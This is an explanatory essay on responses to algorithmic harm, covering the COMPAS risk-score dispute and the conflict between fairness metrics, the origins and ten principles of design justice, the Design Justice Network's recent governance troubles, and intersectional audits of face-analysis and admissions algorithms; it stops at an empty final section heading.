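# Design Justice and Technology Refusal as Responses to Algorithmic Harm

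## Algorithmic harm and the fairness metrics meant to measure it

Design justice and technology refusal are two responses to algorithmic harm, the damage an automated system does to people through its outputs, its purpose or its collection of data. Design justice is a framework and a movement whose members ask who benefits from a design and who carries its burdens. They want the design to be led by affected communities, the people who bear a system's consequences whether or not they use it. Refusal means openly rejecting a system, a study or a demand for data, usually while saying what should exist instead. Both grew out of activist, feminist, Indigenous and disability politics, and both became alternatives to research in computer science and statistics that aims to make algorithms fair by testing whether they treat groups alike and adjusting them until they do.

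These systems use past records to score a person or a place, and somebody then acts on the score. A developer takes old cases with known outcomes (loans repaid or not, defendants rearrested or not), looks for the traits that went with each outcome, and applies the pattern to new cases. A judge setting bail may see an estimate of how likely the defendant is to be rearrested. Benefits offices use scores to choose which claims to investigate, employers use them to rank applicants, and police commanders use them to decide where to send patrols.

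Risk scores are sometimes wrong. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, begins with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman in Florida. Police arrested her after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and then dropped them. Software rated her risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, got a 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases prove little about a tool, since any forecasting tool is sometimes wrong. The more serious charge is that the errors fall more heavily on one group than on another, which takes thousands of cases to establish.

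Surveillance harms people even when the system has made no mistake about them individually. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) points out that when software sends extra patrols to a neighbourhood, innocent residents run a greater risk of being stopped, searched, arrested or killed. The extra patrols also record more crime, which raises the next forecast. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes this loop as arising even from randomly generated crime histories.

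Misclassification is a different kind of harm, in which a system puts a person in the wrong category or has no category that fits. Software that guesses gender from a face and allows only two answers will misclassify anyone who is neither. People may also be unable to see the categories they are put in. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, which the lender Capital One used to choose which credit card to show them. A visitor in the wrong segment might see worse terms and never learn that better ones existed.

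### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the software that scored Borden and Prater, was made by Northpointe, which now does business as equivant. It uses 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others filled in by staff from criminal records. None asks about race, but one asks whether a parent was ever jailed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company later said that most of the questions concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

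Broward County in Florida used COMPAS scores mainly to decide on release before trial, while Wisconsin judges used them in sentencing. One Wisconsin judge, after seeing Paul Zilly's scores, threw out a plea deal that would have meant a year in county jail and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, one of COMPAS's creators, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that using his score at sentencing violated due process. He lost in the state Supreme Court in July 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling a year later, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*.

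ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained Broward County's COMPAS scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court files. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, and any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. It had given low scores to 47.7% of white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who did. After the reporters controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score.

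Northpointe reanalyzed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that a flag meant the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this. They show that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a judge would have had no reason to interpret a flag differently by race.

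ProPublica and Northpointe also disagreed over samples. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters defended including people with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis because the method allowed for time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake elsewhere: they had applied their two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. This left over 40% too many reoffenders in the main dataset and raised the reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake has little effect on the central charge, because the disputed 44.9% and 23.5% are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. It does lower the share of flagged people who reoffended, the measure Northpointe relied on.

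### The metrics, and why they conflict

Every figure in the dispute comes from one count of people by whether the tool flagged them and whether they reoffended. A fairness metric is a statistical test of whether a system treats groups, or similar individuals, alike. The usual group tests compare rates such as these:

- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who would not have done the predicted thing.
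- The true positive rate is the share flagged among people who did do it. The remainder, the ones the tool missed, make up the false negative rate.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people whom the tool flagged correctly.

ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but were scored as high risk, and false negative rates, the share of people who reoffended but were scored as low risk. Northpointe compared positive predictive values, the share of people scored as high risk who reoffended. Statisticians call equal error rates across groups "error rate balance" or "equalized odds," and equal positive predictive values "predictive parity." Calibration, which is closely related to predictive parity, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group.

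The two kinds of equality can conflict. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 members of group A and 200 members of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 120 |
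| Everyone the tool flags | 375 | 150 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| People wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

People in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, though the tool appears to treat both groups the same to someone reading the score. Equalizing the false positive rates would make a flag less reliable in group B than in group A. If the tool wrongly flagged 15% of group B's non-reoffenders, as it does in group A, it would flag 120 people in group B wrongly and 120 rightly. A flag would then be right half the time in group B and four times out of five in group A.

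The arithmetic is general. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags p × TPR of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and those wrong flags are spread over the 1 − p of the group that does not reoffend. So:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

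The false positive rate (FPR) is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%, for group B. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates (p), their FPRs must differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived an equivalent relation and applied it to COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Any cutoff that gave both groups the same PPV therefore had to produce unequal false positive or false negative rates.

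The identity does not determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. In ProPublica's counts, the rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the difference in reoffending rates alone accounts for a factor of 1.63. Black defendants' slightly higher positive predictive value lowers the ratio, but COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which raises it. A single cutoff tends to produce that difference when one group's scores run higher. Moving the cutoff would change the size of the gap, but when ProPublica counted only the top scores as a flag, the disparity was larger, about three to one.

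Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version for scores that take many values. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and a method can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases approximately holds. The same limit applies to scores assigned by human judges.

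ProPublica's journalists took the proofs as confirmation, reporting in December 2016, in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, that the disparity arose from the test's design. Others took the proofs as clearing Northpointe. The proofs alone support neither reading, because they don't establish which kind of equality matters, and that depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova worked through a simple case in which every flagged defendant gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average extra penalty for a Black defendant who would not have reoffended is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If flagged defendants get twelve months and the others get nothing, ProPublica's error rates give an extra penalty of about two and a half months. If a flag brought help instead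 of custody, the same gap would benefit Black defendants.

The value of p is also uncertain, because everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by arrests. A person flagged as high risk who commits a crime and escapes notice counts as a false positive, and one whom police arrest without good cause can count as a correct prediction. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that error rates are therefore a poor guide to what fairness constraints sacrifice, because arrest data are skewed by race. Using causal methods on the COMPAS data, they find that common statistical models widen the racial disparity already in the records. They also find that fairness constraints need not reduce the accuracy that matters. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had attributed the disparity in part to Black defendants' more frequent prior arrests, and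 had argued that equalising error rates sacrifices some public safety. The objection to arrest data is strong, but it also limits Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own case. If, as they say, reliable figures on who commits crime do not exist, neither side can say how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing and how much from conduct.

Before COMPAS became famous, Dwork and colleagues had proposed individual fairness, an alternative to comparing group averages which holds that a system should treat similar people similarly. Formally, someone first fixes a distance between any two people, from 0 (alike for the purpose at hand) to 1, and the system's outcome probabilities for the two may differ by no more than that distance. Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have chances of approval at most ten percentage points apart. The rule therefore depends on the distance, which Dwork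 and colleagues admitted was among the hardest parts of their scheme to obtain. They suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. A system can also satisfy the rule trivially by giving everybody the same result. Arguments about inequality are often about people who are far apart, and for them, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes, the rule requires nothing in particular.

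### A research community

Researchers were discussing these questions before the COMPAS story broke. In December 2014 a one-day workshop met in Montreal alongside a leading machine-learning conference. In the announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, its organisers cited a White House review of big data and asked, among other things, which formal properties of fairness were meaningful. They presented the issues as constraints on machine learning and as problems open to "novel computational solutions". Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended, was delighted that the workshop happened at all. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that, as far as she knew, nobody was working on such questions when she left her job to study them in 2011.

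By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference at New York University, with more than 450 people and 17 peer-reviewed papers. Foundations funded the first year of the conference, known since 2020 as FAccT, as did Google and Facebook's research arm. The proceedings, published by PMLR, include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of how commercial software classifies gender from faces. But *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), which summarised an expert workshop held that March, described the underlying science as still "in a nascent state".

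The conference has grown a great deal since. In 2026 it received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325, according to FAccT (2026). The largest group of accepted papers, 115, dealt mainly with evaluation, while 40 dealt with power and practice and 32 with building and deploying systems. COMPAS remains the field's most studied case, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

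Wu and colleagues describe the key concepts of fairness as unsettled and propose, as a compromise, minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of one another. This is workable and makes the designer state how bad each kind of error is, but the designer still has to choose false negatives as the rate to equalise. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) ask a more basic question, which is what a system for deciding on detention would look like under each of six theories of justice. On a strict free-market view, for instance, the system would set a price on release instead of predicting anything, much as American cash bail already does.

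### What a metric takes as given

A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups, which presupposes that the system will be used. No false positive rate amounts to a recommendation against scoring people at all, and the case for ending risk scores starts from that limitation. Passing a fairness test can even help a system gain acceptance. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* imagines a company telling a judge that "we have mathematically proven it is fair", with academic papers to back it up. The claim might be true for one metric without settling whether a tool whose creator wanted to stay away from the courts should be used in sentencing.

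Fairness metrics also depend on the categories in the data. The Broward County data used the sheriff's office's records of race and counted whatever led to an arrest as crime. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, and a tool can have equal error rates for Black and white people, and for men and women, but still do badly by Black women. Wu and colleagues note that there are hundreds of possible combinations, so equality across all of them is hard to achieve. Equal outcomes don't guarantee a fair process either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, in tests on COMPAS data, models that met limits on unequal outcomes were still often procedurally unfair.

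The hardest assumption to see is that harm means error. Loi and colleagues compare software that predicts crime from historical records with a system of evenly spread cameras that responds to crimes in progress. They think the predictive system would be more unfair even if a stricter standard for acting on its predictions gave the two systems equal false positive rates, because its forecasts work only where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime in particular places. The argument rests on an intuition that not everyone will share, and they set aside privacy and consent, on which they concede that cameras may be worse. But it does distinguish making errors about people from treating them unjustly, and advocates of design justice make the same point when they object that equal treatment can leave an unequal starting position intact. In the worked example, the metrics would be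 the same whether the 300 people correctly flagged in group A and the 120 in group B then got a treatment place or a longer stay in jail.

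## Design justice: its origins, principles and central idea

In June 2017, Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary, transgender design researcher then on the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went through security at Detroit's airport. For each body scan, an officer presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The software compares the traveller's shape with a statistical norm for that sex and marks any area that differs too much. The scanner marks Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer selects female and their chest if the officer selects male, so they are searched by hand either way. Costanza-Chock (2020) recounts in *Design Justice* that a male officer in Detroit called out that he would do the search, but a female officer stopped him, asked Costanza-Chock's preference, and did it herself in front of a line of passengers.

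A third button would not have helped much, because every part of the system is built on the same assumption. The interface has two options. The data describe two kinds of body, so the software would have no norm to compare a third kind with. The risk model treats distance from the norm as a sign of danger. The Transportation Security Administration, the American agency that runs the checkpoints, calls for an officer of the gender the traveller presents, a rule that officers cannot apply to someone who presents as neither. Fixing any one of these parts would leave the traveller in much the same position.

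The story is one person's account, and Costanza-Chock infers what the software does from the places it marks. The details also vary slightly between tellings, and in Costanza-Chock's earlier *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, the yellow blocks first appear over both chest and groin. The story can't be used to estimate how often scanners stop trans travellers, but it does point to a gap in the fairness metrics. An auditor checking the scanner for gender bias could compare false alarms among men and women and find no difference, because the officers have already entered every nonbinary traveller as one or the other. Costanza-Chock writes that most trans people know about the problem from experience, while most other people have never noticed it.

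Design justice starts from that difference in knowledge. Costanza-Chock provisionally describes it as both a framework for analysis and a community of practice. The framework is used to examine who benefits from a design, who is burdened by it, and whether it strengthens or weakens existing inequalities. The community consists of designers, organisers, artists, technologists and researchers who want those burdens shared more fairly. They also want the people concerned to take a real part in decisions, and Indigenous, diasporic and other community traditions of design to be recognised. "Design" here covers posters, buildings, software and institutions. Costanza-Chock counts the allocation of American visas as an algorithm that has long favoured white and wealthy applicants.

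### The matrix of domination

Design justice takes its main analytical tool, the matrix of domination, from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination* (Collins, 1990) treats race, class and gender as interlocking systems of oppression that act on a person together instead of adding up one by one. Collins stressed those three because they had done most to shape Black women's lives, and she expected other systems to matter for other people. Advocates of design justice usually add disability, sexuality, gender identity and settler colonialism.

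Hardly anyone in the matrix of domination is purely a victim or a beneficiary. Costanza-Chock, waiting at the scanner, expected an embarrassing search but, as a white US citizen with a university post, did not fear detention or deportation. A Muslim immigrant with the same body might have feared both.

In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the term intersectionality to describe a related gap in American discrimination law. When Black women sued General Motors, the court rejected their claim because the company hired women, who were white, and Black workers, who were men. Crenshaw also noted that when courts let Black women use only statistics about Black women, there were usually too few of them at the company to establish a pattern. An auditor who checks a risk score for combinations of race and sex can also find too few people in each group.

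Collins first described how people experience and resist oppression at the levels of personal biography, the community and its culture, and social institutions. Costanza-Chock applies these levels to design. A sign-up form that offers only two genders affects the individual, a platform's moderation rules affect the community, and the priorities of research funders and standards bodies affect whole institutions.

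Collins also divides power into four domains, called structural, disciplinary, hegemonic and interpersonal in *Black Feminist Thought*. The structural domain covers laws and large institutions, and the disciplinary domain covers the rules and surveillance that organisations use to manage people. The hegemonic domain covers the ideas that make an arrangement look natural, and the interpersonal domain covers how people treat one another day to day. Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, presents the domains as tools for analysing power relations. In the airport example, they would be the state's authority to screen travellers, the scan-and-search routine, the belief that every body is plainly male or female, and the face the officer made during the search. A better scanner would change the routine but perhaps none of the other three.

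The matrix is a useful guide to where to look, but it doesn't measure harm. Nobody can use it to calculate whether a scanner does more harm to a Black woman whose hair sets off a search or to a nonbinary traveller, or whose complaint a designer should deal with first. Collins also thought that every group's knowledge is partial, including that of oppressed groups. "No one group has a clear angle of vision," she wrote. The case for letting affected communities lead therefore has to be that they know things the designers don't and live with the result, not that they are always right.

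### Earlier movements

Scandinavian trade unionists had made a version of that case half a century earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s they worried that managers would use new machines to cut jobs and take the skill out of those that remained. Working with software developers such as the Norwegian Kristen Nygaard, they made the choice of technology part of collective bargaining. In the best-known project, UTOPIA, the Nordic Graphic Workers Union worked with researchers and technologists, and newspaper typographers helped develop page-layout software. Earlier attempts had failed, partly because the available technology was too limited.

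This became the field of participatory design, in which future users take part throughout the design process. The typographers had the support of a union, which most people who attend design workshops lack. Costanza-Chock complains that American practitioners often dropped the concern with workplace democracy and that some companies reduced the method to a way of collecting product ideas from the public.

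Participatory action research contributed the idea that the people being studied should be fellow researchers who help decide the questions and what happens after the research. Costanza-Chock, who places most of their work in this tradition, traces it to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the philosopher John Dewey, and later to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda and the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith.

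Design justice took the slogan "nothing about us without us" from disability activists, who popularised it in the 1980s and 1990s. They attributed much of disability to buildings, institutions and habits that suit some bodies better than others, and rejected the view that it lies in a defective body. Their approach leads to installing a ramp rather than looking for ways to get a wheelchair user out of the wheelchair. Through protests, lawsuits, the Americans with Disabilities Act and pressure on standards bodies, the activists changed how architects and software developers work. Queer and trans people of colour later developed a strand of the movement called disability justice, which tied disability to race, class and colonialism. Costanza-Chock considers this history the cornerstone of design justice because it is the clearest proof that a social movement can make large-scale, lasting changes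 to design.

The immediate model for design justice came from Detroit. Una Lee, the designer who initiated the design justice principles, credits the network principles of the Detroit organisation Allied Media Projects, the digital justice principles of local groups and the story-building activities of Detroit Future Youth. One Allied Media principle is that wherever there is a problem, people are already acting on it. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition had also pioneered the "DiscoTech", short for "discovering technology", a local event where people share what they know about technology.

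### From a workshop to ten principles

On 21 June 2015, 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers met at the Allied Media Conference, then an annual gathering of activists and media makers in Detroit. Lee (2016) explains in *Generating Shared Principles* that they wanted to set design justice apart from "design for good" and "design for social impact", whose practitioners mean well but can fail to address the causes of a problem.

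The participants split into groups and examined Detroit projects that the design and business press had praised: a winter coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag, a luxury watch company that advertised its local workforce, and an economic development organisation. For each, they drew overlapping circles showing who had taken part in the design, who had benefited and who had been harmed. Homeless Detroiters appeared in both the benefit and harm circles. They got a warm coat, but it kept them on the street and gave its designer a business, while doing little about the reasons people were homeless. Across the projects, the people harmed had played little or no part in the design.

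The groups then discussed how a community could drive each stage of a design project, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. Their suggestions were looser than the later text, and included "throwing giant dance parties" as a way of doing design justice.

Thirty practitioners and organisers met again on 17 June 2016, as Lee (2016) reports in *2016 Network Gathering*, and the network dates its founding from that year. The organisers revised the draft principles at the 2017 conference and released the current version in 2018. It opens with the movement's central complaint, that the people whom design decisions hurt most tend to have the least influence over them, and then lists ten commitments.

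The first and ninth principles concern purpose. Under the first, signatories use design to sustain, heal and empower their communities and to seek liberation from exploitative systems. Under the ninth, they work towards non-exploitative solutions that reconnect people with the earth and one another.

The second, fifth and sixth principles concern authority. Signatories put the voices of the people directly affected at the centre, see the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert, and hold that everyone is an expert on their own experience and has something to contribute.

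The third principle is that a design's effect on a community matters more than the designer's intentions. The fourth is that change emerges from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, rather than arriving at the end of one.

The other three principles concern what the community already has and what it keeps after the designer leaves. Signatories share knowledge and tools (the seventh) and work towards sustainable results that the community leads and controls (the eighth). Before designing anything new, they look for what already works locally, including traditional and Indigenous practice (the tenth), and may find that no new design is needed.

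The principles can conflict, and there is no rule for ranking them. If the residents of a neighbourhood want cameras on their street, the eighth principle favours installing them, but the first, on most readings within the movement, does not. The sixth principle ties expertise to lived experience. It is hard to dispute if it means that a wheelchair user knows more than an architect about using a wheelchair. It need not mean that any resident's view on encryption is as good as a cryptographer's, which would be much harder to defend.

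### Leading a design and being consulted about it

The sleeping-bag coat shows how design justice differs from design for good, in which professionals choose both the problem and the people to help. Two other approaches are easier to confuse with design justice because their practitioners also study the people they design for.

In user-centred design, the recommended method in many companies and government bodies, designers observe the people who will use a product, test versions on them and revise. Costanza-Chock objects that this does not specify which users designers should consider. For example, when an American website defaults to English, visitors who read only Spanish tend to leave. If the designers then test Spanish and English menus on the remaining visitors, the English menu performs better, which seems to justify the original choice. A system may also affect people who do not use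 it. Judges and court staff used COMPAS, and a team could have made the software pleasant for them to use without considering defendants.

Inclusive design is closer still to design justice. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, which Costanza-Chock counts as an ally, regards disability as a mismatch between a person and a product, and its designers aim for "one size fits one" by letting each user adapt a shared system. Costanza-Chock cautions that personalised systems often depend on tracking people and collecting their data. A company can also build a highly adaptable product while making every decision about it itself. An inclusive designer might produce a scanner that recognised nonbinary bodies, whereas in a design justice process the travellers whom scanners now single out would lead the work and could conclude that nobody should build it.

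Costanza-Chock uses a ladder of participation that the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969. It rises from participation for show, through exchanges of information, to partnership and control. Most projects that designers call participatory sit in the middle, and their position can change during the work. A team may listen carefully while gathering ideas, then take back control when it is time to choose one.

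There are two arguments for moving to the top. The first is that justice requires giving people who bear the consequences of a decision power over it, while at present most of the money, patents and credit go to professional designers and their employers. The second is that affected people have practical experience that outsiders lack and are bad at imagining. Costanza-Chock points to a meta-analysis that discredited "disability simulation", in which a non-disabled person spends some time in a wheelchair. Such a person has none of a regular wheelchair user's skills, so they overestimate what disability takes away. They are also likely to think of fixing the body, when wheelchair users may care more about fixing the building.

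The research on knowledge is a good reason to include affected people on the design team, though their membership alone may not be enough. Costanza-Chock reports studies in which even diverse teams pictured a user from the dominant group unless someone specified otherwise. The research is a weaker reason for affected people to own the result. That claim rests mainly on justice, and it would hold even if a professional team could sometimes produce a better product.

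Design justice also depends on knowing who the community is. Costanza-Chock's answer is to work under organisations led by and accountable to marginalised people. On a project about gentrification, many planners would bring landlords, developers, officials, new residents and long-standing tenants together in one meeting. A design justice team might interview all of them but would take direction from a group representing the tenants facing displacement. This stops the better-connected parties from dominating the discussion, but the problem of representation remains within the tenants' group, whose leaders may disagree with its members or with each other.

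### Who speaks for the movement

The same problem arises for design justice itself. Most outsiders meet the idea through Costanza-Chock's book. Costanza-Chock acknowledges a tension, raised by an anonymous reviewer, between setting out a framework as a single author and claiming to amplify knowledge that a movement produced. The book credits the Design Justice Network with the key ideas and prints the network's principles ahead of Costanza-Chock's own definition, and Costanza-Chock takes the blame for errors. That is a fair way to handle credit, but a white professor at a famous university, as Costanza-Chock then was, still chose how to present the ideas.

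Any individual or organisation can sign the Design Justice Network's principles. More than 300 had signed when Costanza-Chock was writing, and the network now reports thousands of signatories. Volunteers have translated the principles into 17 languages. In its translation guidelines, the network acknowledges that the original reflects a North American position.

Until 2020 the network's members met every year at the Allied Media Conference. Then the pandemic moved everything online, local groups known as nodes formed in many places, and the network began to offer paid membership. Benefits included access to its chat space, event invitations and a discount on Costanza-Chock's book. In 2021 and 2022 fees brought in about $75,000 a year, nearly all of which went to three contractors. Two foundation grants then provided $375,000 a year for 2023 and 2024.

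Unpaid volunteers were still running the Design Justice Network at the end of 2024. In the network's *2024 End of Year Update To all Members & Signatories* (2024), its steering committee apologised for not having published regular budgets, admitted to unspecified mistakes, and said it no longer wanted an unpaid committee to be responsible for major fundraising and managing contractors. It also announced a routine pause in communications for December and January. The committee was rethinking the network's structure at the time and wanted to move it away from academia and industry and back to "place-based community organizing".

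The Design Justice Network's *You're invited* (2025), sent that April, then set out a plan to give small grants to local nodes, steer them from reading groups for professionals towards social movements, and end the special benefits of paid membership, which favoured people with money to spare. By June there was "open conflict" (Design Justice Network, 2025). The committee hired an outside mediator, invited nine nodes to nominate delegates, and put off the decision on membership until new people had joined.

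In January 2026 the Design Justice Network (2026) described a "rupture" with former committee members and contractors, and said it was not in mediation with them. The committee's updates don't include an explanation of the dispute or the other side's account, so outsiders can't judge who was at fault. By then the committee had met five nodes and an advisory council to discuss replacing its structure, and it promised to report the outcome early in the year. It had also granted $50,000 to a learning programme run by Lee's studio and set aside $5,000 each for activities that three local nodes chose or recommended. The network had about $103,000 left at the end of 2025. In the summer of 2026 it was still organising events, including an online talk on 31 August by La Maraña, a Puerto Rican participatory design group.

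The same five people signed the November 2024 and January 2026 updates. Under the network's published rules, the existing committee approves new members by consensus. These are ordinary difficulties for a volunteer organisation whose budget grew fivefold and whose grants then ran out, and they don't refute the principles. But they show how hard it is to share control, even among people who have all signed a promise to do so and have no company or government agency to negotiate with.

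## Judging an algorithm by just outcomes instead of equal treatment

Costanza-Chock applies design justice to scoring systems in *Design Values*, the first chapter of *Design Justice*. They object to the assumption, behind most fairness research, that an algorithm is fair if it treats individuals alike and spreads its mistakes evenly across groups. Collins had criticised the same assumption in American law. She wrote that in the decades after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, equality came to mean treating everyone the same, regardless of how past discrimination had affected them. For example, an admissions officer who applies one standard to every applicant still favours those whose schools had better teachers.

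One of Costanza-Chock's three conclusions is that nobody should spend money making a tool such as COMPAS less biased, because a better risk score would still help run the prison system. They are a prison abolitionist and want courts to cut pretrial detention as far as possible and eventually end it. A reader who thinks courts must hold some defendants before trial has little reason to agree, and could add that judges will keep detaining people in the meantime, whether or not the score is made less biased.

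Where bias audits are worth doing, Costanza-Chock wants auditors to check combinations of characteristics. For a risk score, that means calculating separate false positive rates for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Costanza-Chock also wants designers to debate what distribution of benefits and harms would be just, instead of taking equal treatment as the goal. They do not prescribe an answer, but they object that the question "is not even on the table".

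### Auditing combinations of groups

The demand for intersectional audits has the best evidence behind it, most of it from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two photograph collections that researchers used to test such software, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They built a balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker using dermatologists' six-point skin scale, and ran them through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii.

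All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women. Error rates reached 34.7% for that group but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An average can hide a gap of this size. Suppose darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, and the software misjudges 35% of them and 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is then 2.7%, which a buyer might think excellent.

Costanza-Chock wants manufacturers to test routinely for performance gaps between groups, using what Buolamwini calls intersectional benchmarks. Engineers might approve a soap dispenser if it works for "a user" more than 95% of the time. With an intersectional benchmark, the dispenser would have to meet that standard separately for each group, including people with dark skin, whose hands some dispensers have often failed to detect.

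Companies can meet such benchmarks when they try. A second audit, published by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019, found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM, 4% for Megvii and under 2% for Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This pattern is consistent with publicity having caused the improvement, but five companies are too few to prove it. Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. These results are for software of that period and may not apply to current products.

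Accuracy was only part of the problem. The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann observes that a better-balanced set of faces does not change the institutions that use face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru have each stressed this limitation elsewhere. A police force can track people more effectively with software that recognises everyone. The benchmark also had only two genders, so a system could score perfectly and still misclassify Costanza-Chock.

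### Two tests of an admissions algorithm

Costanza-Chock explains the difference between equal treatment and a just outcome with an imaginary university that uses an algorithm to admit students. To check whether the algorithm treats men and women alike, an auditor can run a paired test, submitting each application twice and changing only the applicant's gender. Suppose that in 500 pairs the algorithm gives the same answer 450 times, admits only the man 40 times and only the woman 10 times. If gender made no difference, the 50 disagreements should split roughly evenly. A 40 to 10 split would almost never happen by chance, so the university would need to retrain the algorithm and test it again.

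An auditor can extend the test to combinations of characteristics, but the number of versions of each application grows quickly. Costanza-Chock lists race, class, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and citizenship, which would require 64 versions even with only two values for each.

An algorithm can pass all of these tests and still admit very few people from a group. If it rewards advanced mathematics courses and most of the group attend schools that do not offer them, changing the group named on the form will not change the result. The paired test detects whether the algorithm responds to the named group, but not how belonging to that group has already affected the rest of the application.

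An outcome test requires someone to choose a target. Suppose a university is about to admit 1,000 new students, and a group that makes up 20% of the population holds only 300 of the 3,000 places in the three continuing years. Several targets are defensible, and they would give the group very different numbers of new places.

| Target | Places for the group in the new class | Group's share of all 4,000 students |
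|---|---|---|
| Keep the present share | 100 | 10% |
| Match the population in the new class | 200 | 12.5% |
| Match the population across all four years | 500 | 20% |

To match the population across the whole university, the group needs 800 places and has 300, so it must get 500 new places, half the new class. If everyone applied in proportion to their numbers, a member of the group would then be four times as likely to get in as anyone else. The target would also swing from year to year. If the 300 continuing students are spread evenly over their three years, the group will have 700 continuing students the following year and will need only 100 new places, half its share of the population. It will need 100 again in each of the next two years, then 500 when the large class graduates. Admitting 200 a year would reach 20% after four years without these swings.

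Costanza-Chock mentions an even more ambitious target, making up for exclusion over the university's entire history, perhaps by admitting a whole class of women of colour. They use this example to ask what "algorithmic reparations" would look like, and say they are not recommending it everywhere. The thought experiment is useful because equal treatment also produces a distribution of students, which the university has chosen by default.

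### From equal treatment to repair

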